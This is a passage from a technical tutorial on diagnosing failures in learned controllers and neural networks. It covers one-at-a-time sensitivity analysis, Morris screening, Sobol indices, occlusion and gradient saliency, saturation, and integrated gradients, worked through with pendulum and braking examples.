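The errors reverse when either of two features is enough by itself. In the road-sign example, the car needs just one of the sign's direction and its distance to turn right at the first junction. Hiding one changes nothing, so both total effects are zero and neither feature seems to matter. Adding either one when both are hidden raises the probability of turning right by 0.5, so the two main effects add up to 1.0, twice the real difference.

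An engineer with enough compute should therefore measure each feature's effect twice, once by switching it to its failing-case value in the baseline, and once by switching it back to its baseline value in the failing case. With d features this takes 2d + 2 runs, including the baseline and the failing case. If the two effects differ, the feature interacts with at least one other feature. If they agree, it has no interactions or its interactions cancel out.

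### What it costs for the pendulum

In example A, the features are the 40 recorded pushes. Suppose the engineer tries two alternatives to each push: no push, and an equally strong push in the opposite direction. The 80 altered rollouts and the original take about 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. If sensor noise makes it necessary to run each rollout 20 times, the total rises to 1,620 rollouts and 13.5 hours.

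The method's main attraction is that its running time grows in proportion to the number of features. The engineer could also remove the pushes two at a time to test for interactions between pairs, which would take another 6.5 hours for all 780 pairs. Trying all 1.1 trillion on/off combinations of the pushes would take roughly a million years.

Testing pairs of features may be worth the time. If either of two pushes alone would have toppled the rod, removing one doesn't prevent the fall, and only removing both shows that they matter.

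### How much of the space goes untested

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, objected to one-at-a-time analysis with a geometric argument. Scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible inputs form a square for two features, a cube for three and a higher-dimensional cube for more. Start at the centre and move one feature at a time by up to half the width. Every point reached this way lies inside the ball that just touches the faces of the cube. The share of the cube that this ball fills is

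π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ball fills about 79% of a square and 52% of an ordinary cube, according to American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension*. In ten dimensions it fills only 0.25%. For the pendulum's 40 pushes, the share is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

Even these figures overstate how much of the space is explored, because the points lie only on straight lines that cross at the ball's centre, as Saltelli and Annoni also acknowledge. Changing one feature at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, where several features take extreme values together. An analysis that starts at a corner, as in the braking system, covers only the edges that meet there.

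In a system without interactions, the separate effects add up and correctly predict every corner of the cube. For such a system, Saltelli (2016) goes too far in comparing the result to total blindness about what a model does when all its inputs can move. The share of the cube measures how much the engineer has not checked rather than how much the analysis gets wrong. But an engineer rarely knows beforehand that a neural network has no interactions, and changing one input at a time from a single starting point cannot show whether it has any.

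The practice is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% did not properly explore the range of possible inputs. Those papers were about scientific and economic models with uncertain inputs. An engineer studying one recorded failure is asking a narrower question, and changing one feature at a time around that failure is a reasonable start. The objection becomes more serious when the engineer wants to know which features cause failures in general.

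### Morris's method

In 1991 Max Morris proposed repeating the one-at-a-time experiment from many random starting points. Each feature can take one of a few evenly spaced values. The engineer picks a random starting point, changes one feature by a fixed step Δ and reruns the system. The engineer keeps that change, then changes a second feature, and continues in random order until every feature has moved once. Each change gives an *elementary effect*:

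dᵢ(x) = [f(x with xᵢ + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

One such path needs d + 1 runs, so r paths need r(d + 1). In *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) give 10 to 50 as the typical range for r. Ten paths for the pendulum take 410 rollouts, or about 3.4 hours.

Each feature has r effects, measured with the other features set to different values. In the braking system, raising glare from 0 to ⅔ has an effect of 0 if the lens is clean. If the blur is 1, the same step raises the score by 1.0, so the effect is 1.0 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. The standard deviation σ of the effects measures this variation, which here reveals an interaction between glare and blur. According to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), a feature is negligible if its effects are always zero, and its influence is linear and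 independent of the other features if its effects are constant but not zero. If the effects vary, the feature has a curved effect, an interaction or both, and Morris's method cannot distinguish between these.

Morris measured importance by the plain average of the effects, but positive and negative effects can cancel. A push to the right harms a rod that leans right and helps one that leans left, so its average effect on the tilt may be close to zero. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute values and call the result μ*. This gives a reliable ranking but loses the sign of the effects, so it makes sense to compute the plain average as well, which takes no extra runs.

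Campolongo and colleagues also use μ* for groups of features that move together. Grouping the 40 pushes into eight blocks of five reduces the rollouts needed for ten paths from 410 to 90. The engineer can then examine the pushes in the most influential blocks one by one.

### Sobol indices

Morris's method ranks features but doesn't show how much of the variation in the failure score each one accounts for. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do this by letting all the features vary at random and dividing up the variance of the output Y:

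Sᵢ = V[E(Y | xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

The *first-order index* Sᵢ is the share of the variance that fixing feature i would remove, on average. The *total index* Tᵢ is the share that would remain, on average, after fixing every feature except i, and it includes all the interactions of feature i. These shares add up properly only if the features vary independently.

To estimate the indices, the engineer draws two random tables, A and B, each with N rows of feature values. For each feature i, the engineer copies A and replaces column i with the same column from B. With d features, this gives d + 2 tables and N(d + 2) runs. A row of A and the same row of the copy differ only in feature i, so any difference in their scores must come from that feature. *Saltelli Algorithm*, a short technical note, uses half the average squared difference as the estimate of E[V(Y | x₋ᵢ)]. The first-order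 index comes from comparing B with the copy, because their rows share only feature i.

The braking system is simple enough that we can calculate these measures exactly. The table assumes that glare, blur and load are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For Morris's method, each feature has four possible values and Δ is ⅔.

| Feature | μ* | σ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
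| Glare | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Load | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Glare and blur each have a gap of 0.15 between their two indices, which is due to their interaction. Load has no gap and its effects do not vary, so it does not interact with the others. Blur ranks above glare in the table, although resetting either one in the failing case had the same effect of 1.0. That earlier test covered one failure, whereas the table covers the whole range of conditions, in which the amount of blur matters more because the formula squares it.

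The price of this fuller answer is the number of runs:

| Method for the 40 pushes | Rollouts | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, two alternatives each | 81 | 40 minutes |
| Morris, r = 10 | 410 | 3.4 hours |
| Sobol, N = 1,000 | 42,000 | 14.6 days |
| Every on/off combination | 1.1 trillion | about 1 million years |

Running 100 simulators at once would reduce the 14.6 days to about 3.5 hours. Some software uses more runs. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) used a sampling scheme with N(2d + 2) runs, which can also estimate the interaction between each pair of features. For the pendulum, this scheme would take 82,000 rollouts.

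Screening the features with Morris's method first, then computing Sobol indices only for the influential ones, usually takes less computation. If five pushes remain, computing their Sobol indices with N = 1,000 takes 7,000 rollouts, or about 2.4 days.

Rare failures are a problem for both methods. If one rollout in 10,000 fails, 42,000 random rollouts contain about four failures, which is too few to estimate each feature's share of a yes/no score. The engineer can instead use a safety margin as the score, or let the features vary only within a range around the recorded failure.

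### Sensitivity analysis of controllers

Two recent applications to learned controllers vary the physical constants of the simulated machine, such as friction, rather than the policy's observations. This is suited to diagnosing a common failure, in which a policy works in simulation but fails on the real machine because the two differ.

*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that was trained on a linear model of its machine and then failed in laboratory experiments. To find out why, the researchers estimated the average squared slope of the output with respect to each constant, a measure related to the Sobol index that takes less computation. They did this for the failed controller and for one trained on a model of the laboratory equipment. One constant, Kₘ, ranked second for the failed controller and fifth for the other. The researchers concluded that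 a different constant, B_c, may be one of the main reasons for the failure. The ranking gives good reason to suspect B_c, but only correcting its value in the linear model and training again would show whether it was the cause.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) studies controllers that balance a pendulum on a cart. Its sensitivity analysis uses the same kind of average slope, with the inverse of the total reward over 20 seconds as the score. Sensitivity rankings can guide training, because engineers often vary a machine's constants at random to teach the policy to cope with errors in them. But varying more constants doesn't always help. In one case, varying three produced a satisfactory policy, and adding a fourth made the result worse.

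*A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (2026) tested which design choices decide whether a simulated process plant with conventional control loops holds a stable operating point after a 10% increase in throughput. The delay before a measurement reaches the controller had a first-order index of 0.203 and a total index of 0.736. Most of the delay's influence therefore depended on the other design choices, and one-at-a-time analysis could miss that part.

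The choice of score also mattered. The integral time, a second design choice that sets how quickly the controller corrects a lasting error, had a total index of 0.305 when the score was whether the plant held its operating point. Its index was only 0.025 when the score was the damping ratio, a standard measure of how quickly oscillations die out. An engineer who analyzed the damping ratio instead of the actual failure would have dismissed the integral time.

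### Covering parts of an image

For a policy that works from images, the usual form of one-at-a-time analysis is *occlusion*. The engineer covers one region of the image at a time, runs the network again and records the change in its output. A *saliency map* then colours each region by its effect. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, a software library for attribution, describes a rectangular window that slides across the image and usually replaces the pixels with zeros. If windows overlap, the software averages each pixel's scores. Occlusion takes one pass through the network per region, and it needs no simulation because the engineer is explaining a single action.

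But a grey or black square does more than remove information, since it also adds a new shape with sharp edges. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, give the example of a grey square that makes a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. They blurred each region instead:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame of the game and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask with values near 1 around the pixel (i, j) that fade to 0 further away, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The altered frame is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of that location is

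S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where π stands for the network's logits, one for each action. The researchers computed one score for every patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A frame of 80 by 80 pixels has 256 patches, so a map takes 257 passes, including one for the unaltered frame.

The method's best-known diagnosis concerned Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of dots while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained policies played badly. The maps showed that blurring the ghosts had little effect on the policy's output, while blurring the corridors had a clear effect. The researchers then looked at the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. This is a plausible cause, and it shows how a map can direct an engineer to the right part of the training set-up, but the researchers did not report adding a penalty and training again.

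In another test, Greydanus and colleagues planted the fault themselves by training networks to copy an expert player and adding to each frame a row of pixels that revealed the expert's most likely action. They trained other networks with random values in those pixels. The two kinds of network played equally well and looked the same in action, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. This is stronger evidence than the Ms. Pac-Man case because the researchers already knew which networks had been given the hints.

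They also showed videos of one network of each kind to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 35.5% chose the network without the hints. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. The study had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the videos a second time.

Like any one-at-a-time test, these maps can miss features that matter. If two objects on the screen give the policy the same information, blurring either one may have no effect. The method also blurs only the current frame, but these networks had a memory of earlier frames, so a low score for the ball might mean that the network had already computed the ball's path from them. Because the formula squares the change, a map shows that a region mattered but not which action it favoured. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for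 Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later compared several methods of this kind, and other researchers have changed the game itself to test whether conclusions from such maps hold.

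## Gradient attribution, and why it fails where the model is saturated

Occlusion takes 257 passes through the network to map one Atari frame, because it tests one region at a time. An engineer with access to the network's internals can get a number for every pixel from one forward pass and one backward pass. These numbers form the *gradient*. For each feature, it gives the result of a one-at-a-time test as the change h shrinks towards zero:

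∂f/∂xᵢ = lim (h → 0) [f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x)] / h

This slope is Morris's elementary effect with a vanishingly small step. Estimating it by experiment would still take one run per feature, but *backpropagation* calculates all the slopes together.

A milder failure of the braking system in example B shows how. With glare at 0.5, blur at 0.8 and a full load, F = 0.84. The forward pass computes p = x₁·x₂² = 0.32, doubles it to 0.64, which is below the cap, and adds 0.2 for the load. The backward pass starts from F and multiplies the slopes of these steps in reverse order. The slope of F with respect to p is 2. Glare and blur both affect F through p, so the backward pass computes this slope once and uses it for both. The slope of p is x₂² = 0.64 for glare and 2·x₁·x₂ = 0.8 for blur. Multiplying each by 2 gives 1.28 and 1.6. The slope for the load is 0.2, so the gradient is (1.28, 1.6, 0.2).

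In a deep network, the gradients for different features share nearly all of their computation. Captum lists gradient methods as needing one forward and backward pass per example and no baseline, and methods that replace features one at a time as needing one forward pass per feature.

### Gradient saliency and gradient times input

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to map which pixels influence an image classifier. It approximated the score near a given image by a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient. Each pixel on the map gets the absolute value of its coefficient, or the largest of the three absolute values in a colour image. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, so *gradient saliency* measures sensitivity.

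*Gradient times input* estimates how much each feature contributes to the score. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) says that engineers regularly inspect these products to debug linear models. In a deep network, the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients. Suppose a score is 2a + 0.1b, with a = 0.1 and b = 10. The gradient is (2, 0.1), so a small change in a has more effect than the same change in b. But the products are 0.2 and 1.0, so b accounts for most of the score.

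The products are all in the units of the score, so we can compare an angle with a velocity. However, multiplying by the input makes zero the baseline, whether or not zero is a sensible reference. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Similarly, if the pendulum's angle sensor sticks at zero, the faulty reading gets no attribution.

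The products also do not add up to the score when features interact. In the milder braking failure, they are 0.64, 1.28 and 0.20, which total 2.12, but the score is 0.84.

A token enters a language model as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list and must be reduced to a single number. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes several ways to do this, such as adding up the absolute values or taking the plain mean. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

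### Saturation

In the original failing case, (1, 1, 1), the value before the cap is 2. Slightly reducing glare or blur leaves it above 1, so F does not change. The gradient is (0, 0, 0.2), and gradient times input gives the same result. Both methods assign zero to glare and blur, which together produced 1.0 of the 1.2, and make load look like the only cause. If an engineer emptied the vehicle in response, F would fall only to 1.0, which is still twice the failure threshold.

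The calculation is correct, because no small change in glare or blur would help. But the engineer wanted to know why the score is 1.2 and not 0, which is a question about a large change. In *saturation*, small changes to a feature hardly change the output even though the feature matters.

At the baseline, (0, 0, 0), the gradient is also (0, 0, 0.2), here because glare and blur have no effect without each other. Their slopes are large only between the baseline and the input. At (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), for example, the gradient is (0.98, 1.96, 0.2). Integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, deals with saturation by adding up the slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

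Sundararajan and colleagues give an even smaller example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the gradient at the input is zero because the function is flat above x = 1. Using the gradient as the attribution therefore breaks a requirement they consider basic, that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero attribution. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that gradient times input can fail in the same way.

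Saturation is a particular problem in diagnosis because a network that is confidently wrong often has an output close to its limit. An engineer who has a baseline can check the gradient with one more run. The engineer multiplies each slope by the difference between the feature's failing and baseline values, adds up the products and compares the total with the actual difference in score. For the braking system, the total is 0.2 and the actual difference is 1.2. A gap this large means the gradient does not account for the failure. A close match is encouraging but not proof, because errors for different features can cancel.

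### Logits and probabilities

Many networks saturate at the last step, where they convert a logit z into a probability p. With two options, they usually use the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at z = 0, but only about 0.000045 at z = 10.

Suppose a network's logit for "clear road" is 8 times the glare plus 2 times the blur. With both at 1, the logit is 10 and the network gives a 99.995% probability that the road is clear. The gradient of the logit is (8, 2), while the gradient of the probability is about (0.00036, 0.00009). Glare still has four times the slope of blur, so the ranking for this image is unchanged. But if we averaged the probability gradients over many failures, cases with a probability near 0.5 would far outweigh this one.

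Practitioners therefore usually explain the logit, which is the value before it is flattened. In the braking system, the equivalent is the score before the cap, whose gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 4, 0.2).

With more than two options, the ranking itself can change. The usual conversion is then the *softmax*, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The gradient of the probability of option c, in a form that *Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives for a network's internal activations, is

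∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂x)

This formula includes the slopes of all the logits, so a feature can score highly because it lowers a competing option. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities for this reason when they generated images to represent a class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some experimental support for using logits. Its networks respond to a trigger planted in the image, so the correct explanation is known. Attributions of logits located the trigger better than attributions of probabilities.

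However, a single logit can also mislead. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same argument about probabilities. If a network adds 5 times the height of the sun to the logits for both "brake" and "coast", for example, each logit depends strongly on the sun, but the choice between braking and coasting does not. Subtracting one logit from the other removes the shared term, which is another reason to explain the difference between the logits for the action taken and the action wanted.

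None of these choices helps with saturation deeper in the network, because a saturated internal unit can make the logit as flat as the probability.

### Noisy gradients

In deep networks, gradient maps often look like scattered specks. Smilkov and colleagues suggest this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the input. They moved from one image to another that looked the same to the human eye. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed significantly.

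The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Training a classifier rewards correct outputs and usually doesn't directly constrain the slopes, so a network can fit its data well and still have slopes like these.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

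Here M is the original gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Fifty copies take 50 forward and backward passes, which removes some of the speed advantage over occlusion. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the averaged map is slightly less precise about the input itself, because it includes the slopes at nearby points.

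The evidence that SmoothGrad helps is mostly visual. The researchers judged the averaged maps to be more coherent than plain gradients on a random sample of 200 images, but they had no correct attributions to compare them with. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide part of the explanation. A clean-looking map can therefore be misleading, and randomisation tests are one way to check whether it depends on what the network learned.

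Averaging slopes over noisy copies of the input does little for saturation unless the noise is large enough to move copies out of the flat region. In the braking failure at (1, 1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the score capped in more than 99% of copies, so the average slopes for glare and blur stay close to zero.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids pixel-level noise by working with a layer inside the network. An image network's convolutional layers produce a stack of grids, each of which records where a particular pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell and averages the gradients within each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map resembles an occlusion map but takes far less computation.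 However, the map is coarse. In one of the networks tested, it had only 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell represented a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Such a map can locate a cat but can't show that its stripes led the network to answer "tiger cat", and it might highlight the rear of a car without showing whether the network responded to the brake lights. Selvaraju and colleagues restore some detail by multiplying the map by a finer one. Setting negative totals to zero also removes evidence against the answer being explained, which an engineer may need when the network missed the correct answer.

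### Gradients through a whole rollout

So far the gradient has explained a single output. To find out which of the pendulum's 40 pushes caused the fall, the engineer needs the slope of the final tilt with respect to each push. If both the policy and the simulator are differentiable, one backward pass through the entire rollout gives all 40 slopes. As *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang et al., 2026) explains in its survey of differentiable simulators, the compute for this pass does not grow with the number of pushes, but the pass needs the states from the forward run in reverse order.

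Let Aₖ be the derivative of the state after step k with respect to the state before it, and Bₜ the derivative of the state after step t with respect to the push at that step. The effect of push t on the final state s is then

∂s/∂wₜ = A₄₀ · A₃₉ · … · Aₜ₊₁ · Bₜ

For the first push, this is a product of 39 derivatives and B₁. If each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.2 or by 0.8, the results are very different:

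1.2³⁹ ≈ 1,225

0.8³⁹ ≈ 0.00017

With a factor of 0.8, the gradient *vanishes* and the first push appears irrelevant, which may be accurate if the policy corrects early disturbances. With a factor of 1.2, the gradient *explodes*. It is still the correct slope, but only over a tiny range. Extrapolating from it, a change of 0.01 radians in the state after the first push would change the final tilt by about 12 radians, or almost two full turns, but the rod would hit the floor before then.

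Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured this effect on Ant, a simulated walking robot. The variance of the gradient across random runs grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though the average loss was smooth. When they trained the robot with gradients through 400 steps, they found no useful policy, despite an extensive search over training settings. Limiting the size of the gradients did not help.

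Cutting the backward pass into shorter segments produced a walking robot, but only for a narrow range of segment lengths. Shorter segments are much less useful for diagnosis because they remove the long-range effects the engineer is looking for. If the backward pass stops after ten steps, it cannot attribute a fall at step 30 to a push at step 12. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) raises a similar objection to cutting the pass at stiff contacts, which discards information about how an action affects the motion after the contact.

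Thresholds cause a different problem. A yes/no failure score is flat everywhere except at the threshold, so its gradient is zero for almost every rollout. Averaging gradients over random rollouts doesn't help. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz et al., 2022) shows that when a step function has random noise in its input, the average output changes smoothly, yet every sampled gradient is zero. Because the samples have zero variance, the wrong answer looks precise. A safety margin avoids this threshold, but others may remain inside the rollout. ACAS Xu, for example, issues whichever advisory has the best score, so a small change in the intruder's position either leaves the advisory unchanged or switches it to another.

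Replacing a sudden jump with a steep slope doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the gradient is 1,000 in one of every 1,000 rollouts and zero in the rest. The true average is 1, but a sample of 100 rollouts has about a 90% chance of containing only zeros. Simulated collisions and friction can produce gradients like this.

The gradient is also zero when a robot narrowly fails to make contact, which *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to training robots. If a gripper misses a handle by a millimetre, moving it slightly still leaves the handle untouched, so the gradient of the handle's movement with respect to the gripper's position is zero, even though that millimetre caused the failure.

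It is uncertain how much these jumps matter in practice. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) combined gradients through the simulator with estimates that use only the rewards, giving more weight at each step to whichever varied less. This worked well on standard robot control tasks without detecting jumps, and they conclude that variance was the larger obstacle there. But training can average over many rollouts and needs only a useful direction of improvement. An engineer diagnosing one recorded collision can't rely on other rollouts to make up for a misleading gradient at the moment of impact.

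Simulators can also return different gradients for the same physics. Shu and colleagues explain that some differentiate the computation that ran, while others differentiate the equations it approximated. Some use a softer contact model in the backward pass than in the forward pass. This can help with training, but in a diagnosis the attributions may then reflect a gentler collision than the one that occurred.

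The engineer can therefore check the gradient's predictions by changing one or two of the pushes slightly and rerunning the rollout. If the results disagree with the predictions, the engineer can go back to one-at-a-time analysis, which works across contacts and thresholds. Metz and colleagues likewise recommend methods that use only the simulator's outputs when gradients through it fail.

### When a plain gradient is enough

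A plain gradient works well when the engineer cares about small changes, the model is smooth over that range and the output is not saturated. The milder braking failure meets these conditions for a small change in blur. The slope of 1.6 predicts that reducing blur by 0.1 will lower the score by 0.16, and the actual drop is 0.15. Cleaning the lens completely lowers the score by 0.64, but the same slope predicts a drop of 1.28, twice as much.

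This makes the gradient suitable for questions about sensor drift and calibration, such as which reading would affect the torque most if it were off by 1%. For the pendulum, the slopes of the torque with respect to angle and angular velocity show how strongly the policy corrects each one. An engineer can compare these slopes with the settings of a conventional controller. If the motor is at full torque, both slopes are zero, so the engineer should instead explain the torque the network requested before the motor's limit was applied.

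## Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds up gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. In the braking system's failing case, it attributes to glare and blur the 1.0 that the plain gradient misses. The method works on any differentiable network without changes to the network.

### The formula and completeness

The method follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A point on this line is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, moving along the line gradually turns up the brightness. The attribution of feature i is

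IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the end of the line.

*Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. To derive it, write the output along the line as g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule,

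g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0). Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This holds only if the output is continuous, though it can have kinks like those of a ReLU. With a yes/no failure score, every attribution is zero even when the score jumps from 0 to 1.

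### The braking system

With the baseline (0, 0, 0), each point on the line is (α, α, α). The joint effect of glare and blur is 2α³, which reaches the cap at α ≈ 0.794, where α³ = ½. The slope is 2α² for glare and 4α² for blur until the cap, and zero for both after it. The slope for load is 0.2 throughout.

Glare: ∫₀^0.794 2α² dα = ⅔ · ½ = 1/3

Blur: ∫₀^0.794 4α² dα = 4/3 · ½ = 2/3

Load: 0.2

The attributions sum to 1.2, as completeness requires. Blur gets twice as much as glare because the formula squares blur, which makes its slope twice that of glare at every point on this line. The attributions do not predict the effect of a repair. Cleaning the lens would lower the score by 1.0, although blur's attribution is only 0.67.

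### Choosing the number of steps

A real network has no formula to integrate, so the engineer uses a sum:

1. Divide the line from the baseline to the input into m equal steps.
2. Compute the gradient at one point in each step, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
3. Average the m gradients and multiply each feature's average by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
4. Add up the attributions and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

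The last step checks accuracy with little extra computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 integration steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise using more if the error is larger. They used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step. Using the midpoint is often more accurate, as the braking system shows:

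| Points used | Glare | Blur | Load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of 10 steps | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Midpoints of 10 steps | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Midpoints of 50 steps | 0.341 | 0.683 | 0.20 | 1.224 |
| Midpoints of 200 steps | 0.335 | 0.670 | 0.20 | 1.205 |
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

For a total of 1.2, a 5% tolerance is 0.06. Ten midpoints meet it with a gap of 0.02, while ten endpoints miss by 0.16. Going from 10 to 50 midpoints doesn't help here, because the error depends mostly on where the cap falls between two neighbouring points. It is therefore sensible to double the number of steps and check that both the total and the individual attributions barely change, since errors in different features can cancel in the total.

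### The axioms and the methods that break them

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that attributions are hard to judge by experiment, because a strange result might come from the network, the altered inputs or the attribution method. They instead set out *axioms*, properties that any attribution method should have. The first is *sensitivity*, which requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this when the output is saturated. Completeness guarantees it, because the only feature that differs must receive the whole difference in output.

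The second axiom is *implementation invariance*, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ when x₁ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then sets both outputs to zero. The two networks therefore compute the same function. Both give 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

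DeepLIFT, an earlier method, works backwards through the network and replaces each slope with a ratio: the change in a unit's output divided by the change in the value entering it, both measured between the baseline and the input. In the first network, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. The attributions are 3 · ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 · ½ = −0.5 for x₂. In the second network, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. An engineer could therefore get a different diagnosis after retraining a network, even if its behaviour stayed the same. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it uses only the slopes of the function they compute.

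Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks fail on the same example because they discard negative signals on the backward pass. When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, but both methods give x₂ an attribution of zero because the signal that reaches it is always negative. In a diagnosis, they could miss a feature that suppressed the correct action.

### Whether the axioms single out one method

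*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that a set of axioms may be so strict that only one method satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that integrated gradients is singled out in this way. They first considered *path methods*, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. Citing a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, they stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two other axioms. One requires that a feature the model ignores get zero attribution. The other, linearity, requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

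They then proved that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry, meaning that two features get equal attributions if they play the same role in the model and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Both steps have gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and the Shapley value is an average of this kind. The theorem they borrowed also concerns the cost of a project, which normally does not fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall when a feature increases. Daniel Lundstrom and colleagues argued in 2022 that the result therefore needs another axiom to carry over to networks.

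The symmetry argument is also limited, because it restricts only features with identical values. Suppose features with farther to travel start more slowly. Two features with the same values still move together, so they get equal attributions when their roles are the same. But the path is curved whenever the distances differ.

The choice of path can change the diagnosis. If the path for the braking system raises blur to 1 before it raises glare, blur gets 0 and glare gets 1.0, while the total is still 1.2. The axioms rule out some errors, but they do not show that ⅓ and ⅔ are the correct shares.

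### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can have just as large an effect. The table gives exact attributions for the same braking failure with four baselines.

| Baseline (glare, blur, load) | Score at baseline | Glare | Blur | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
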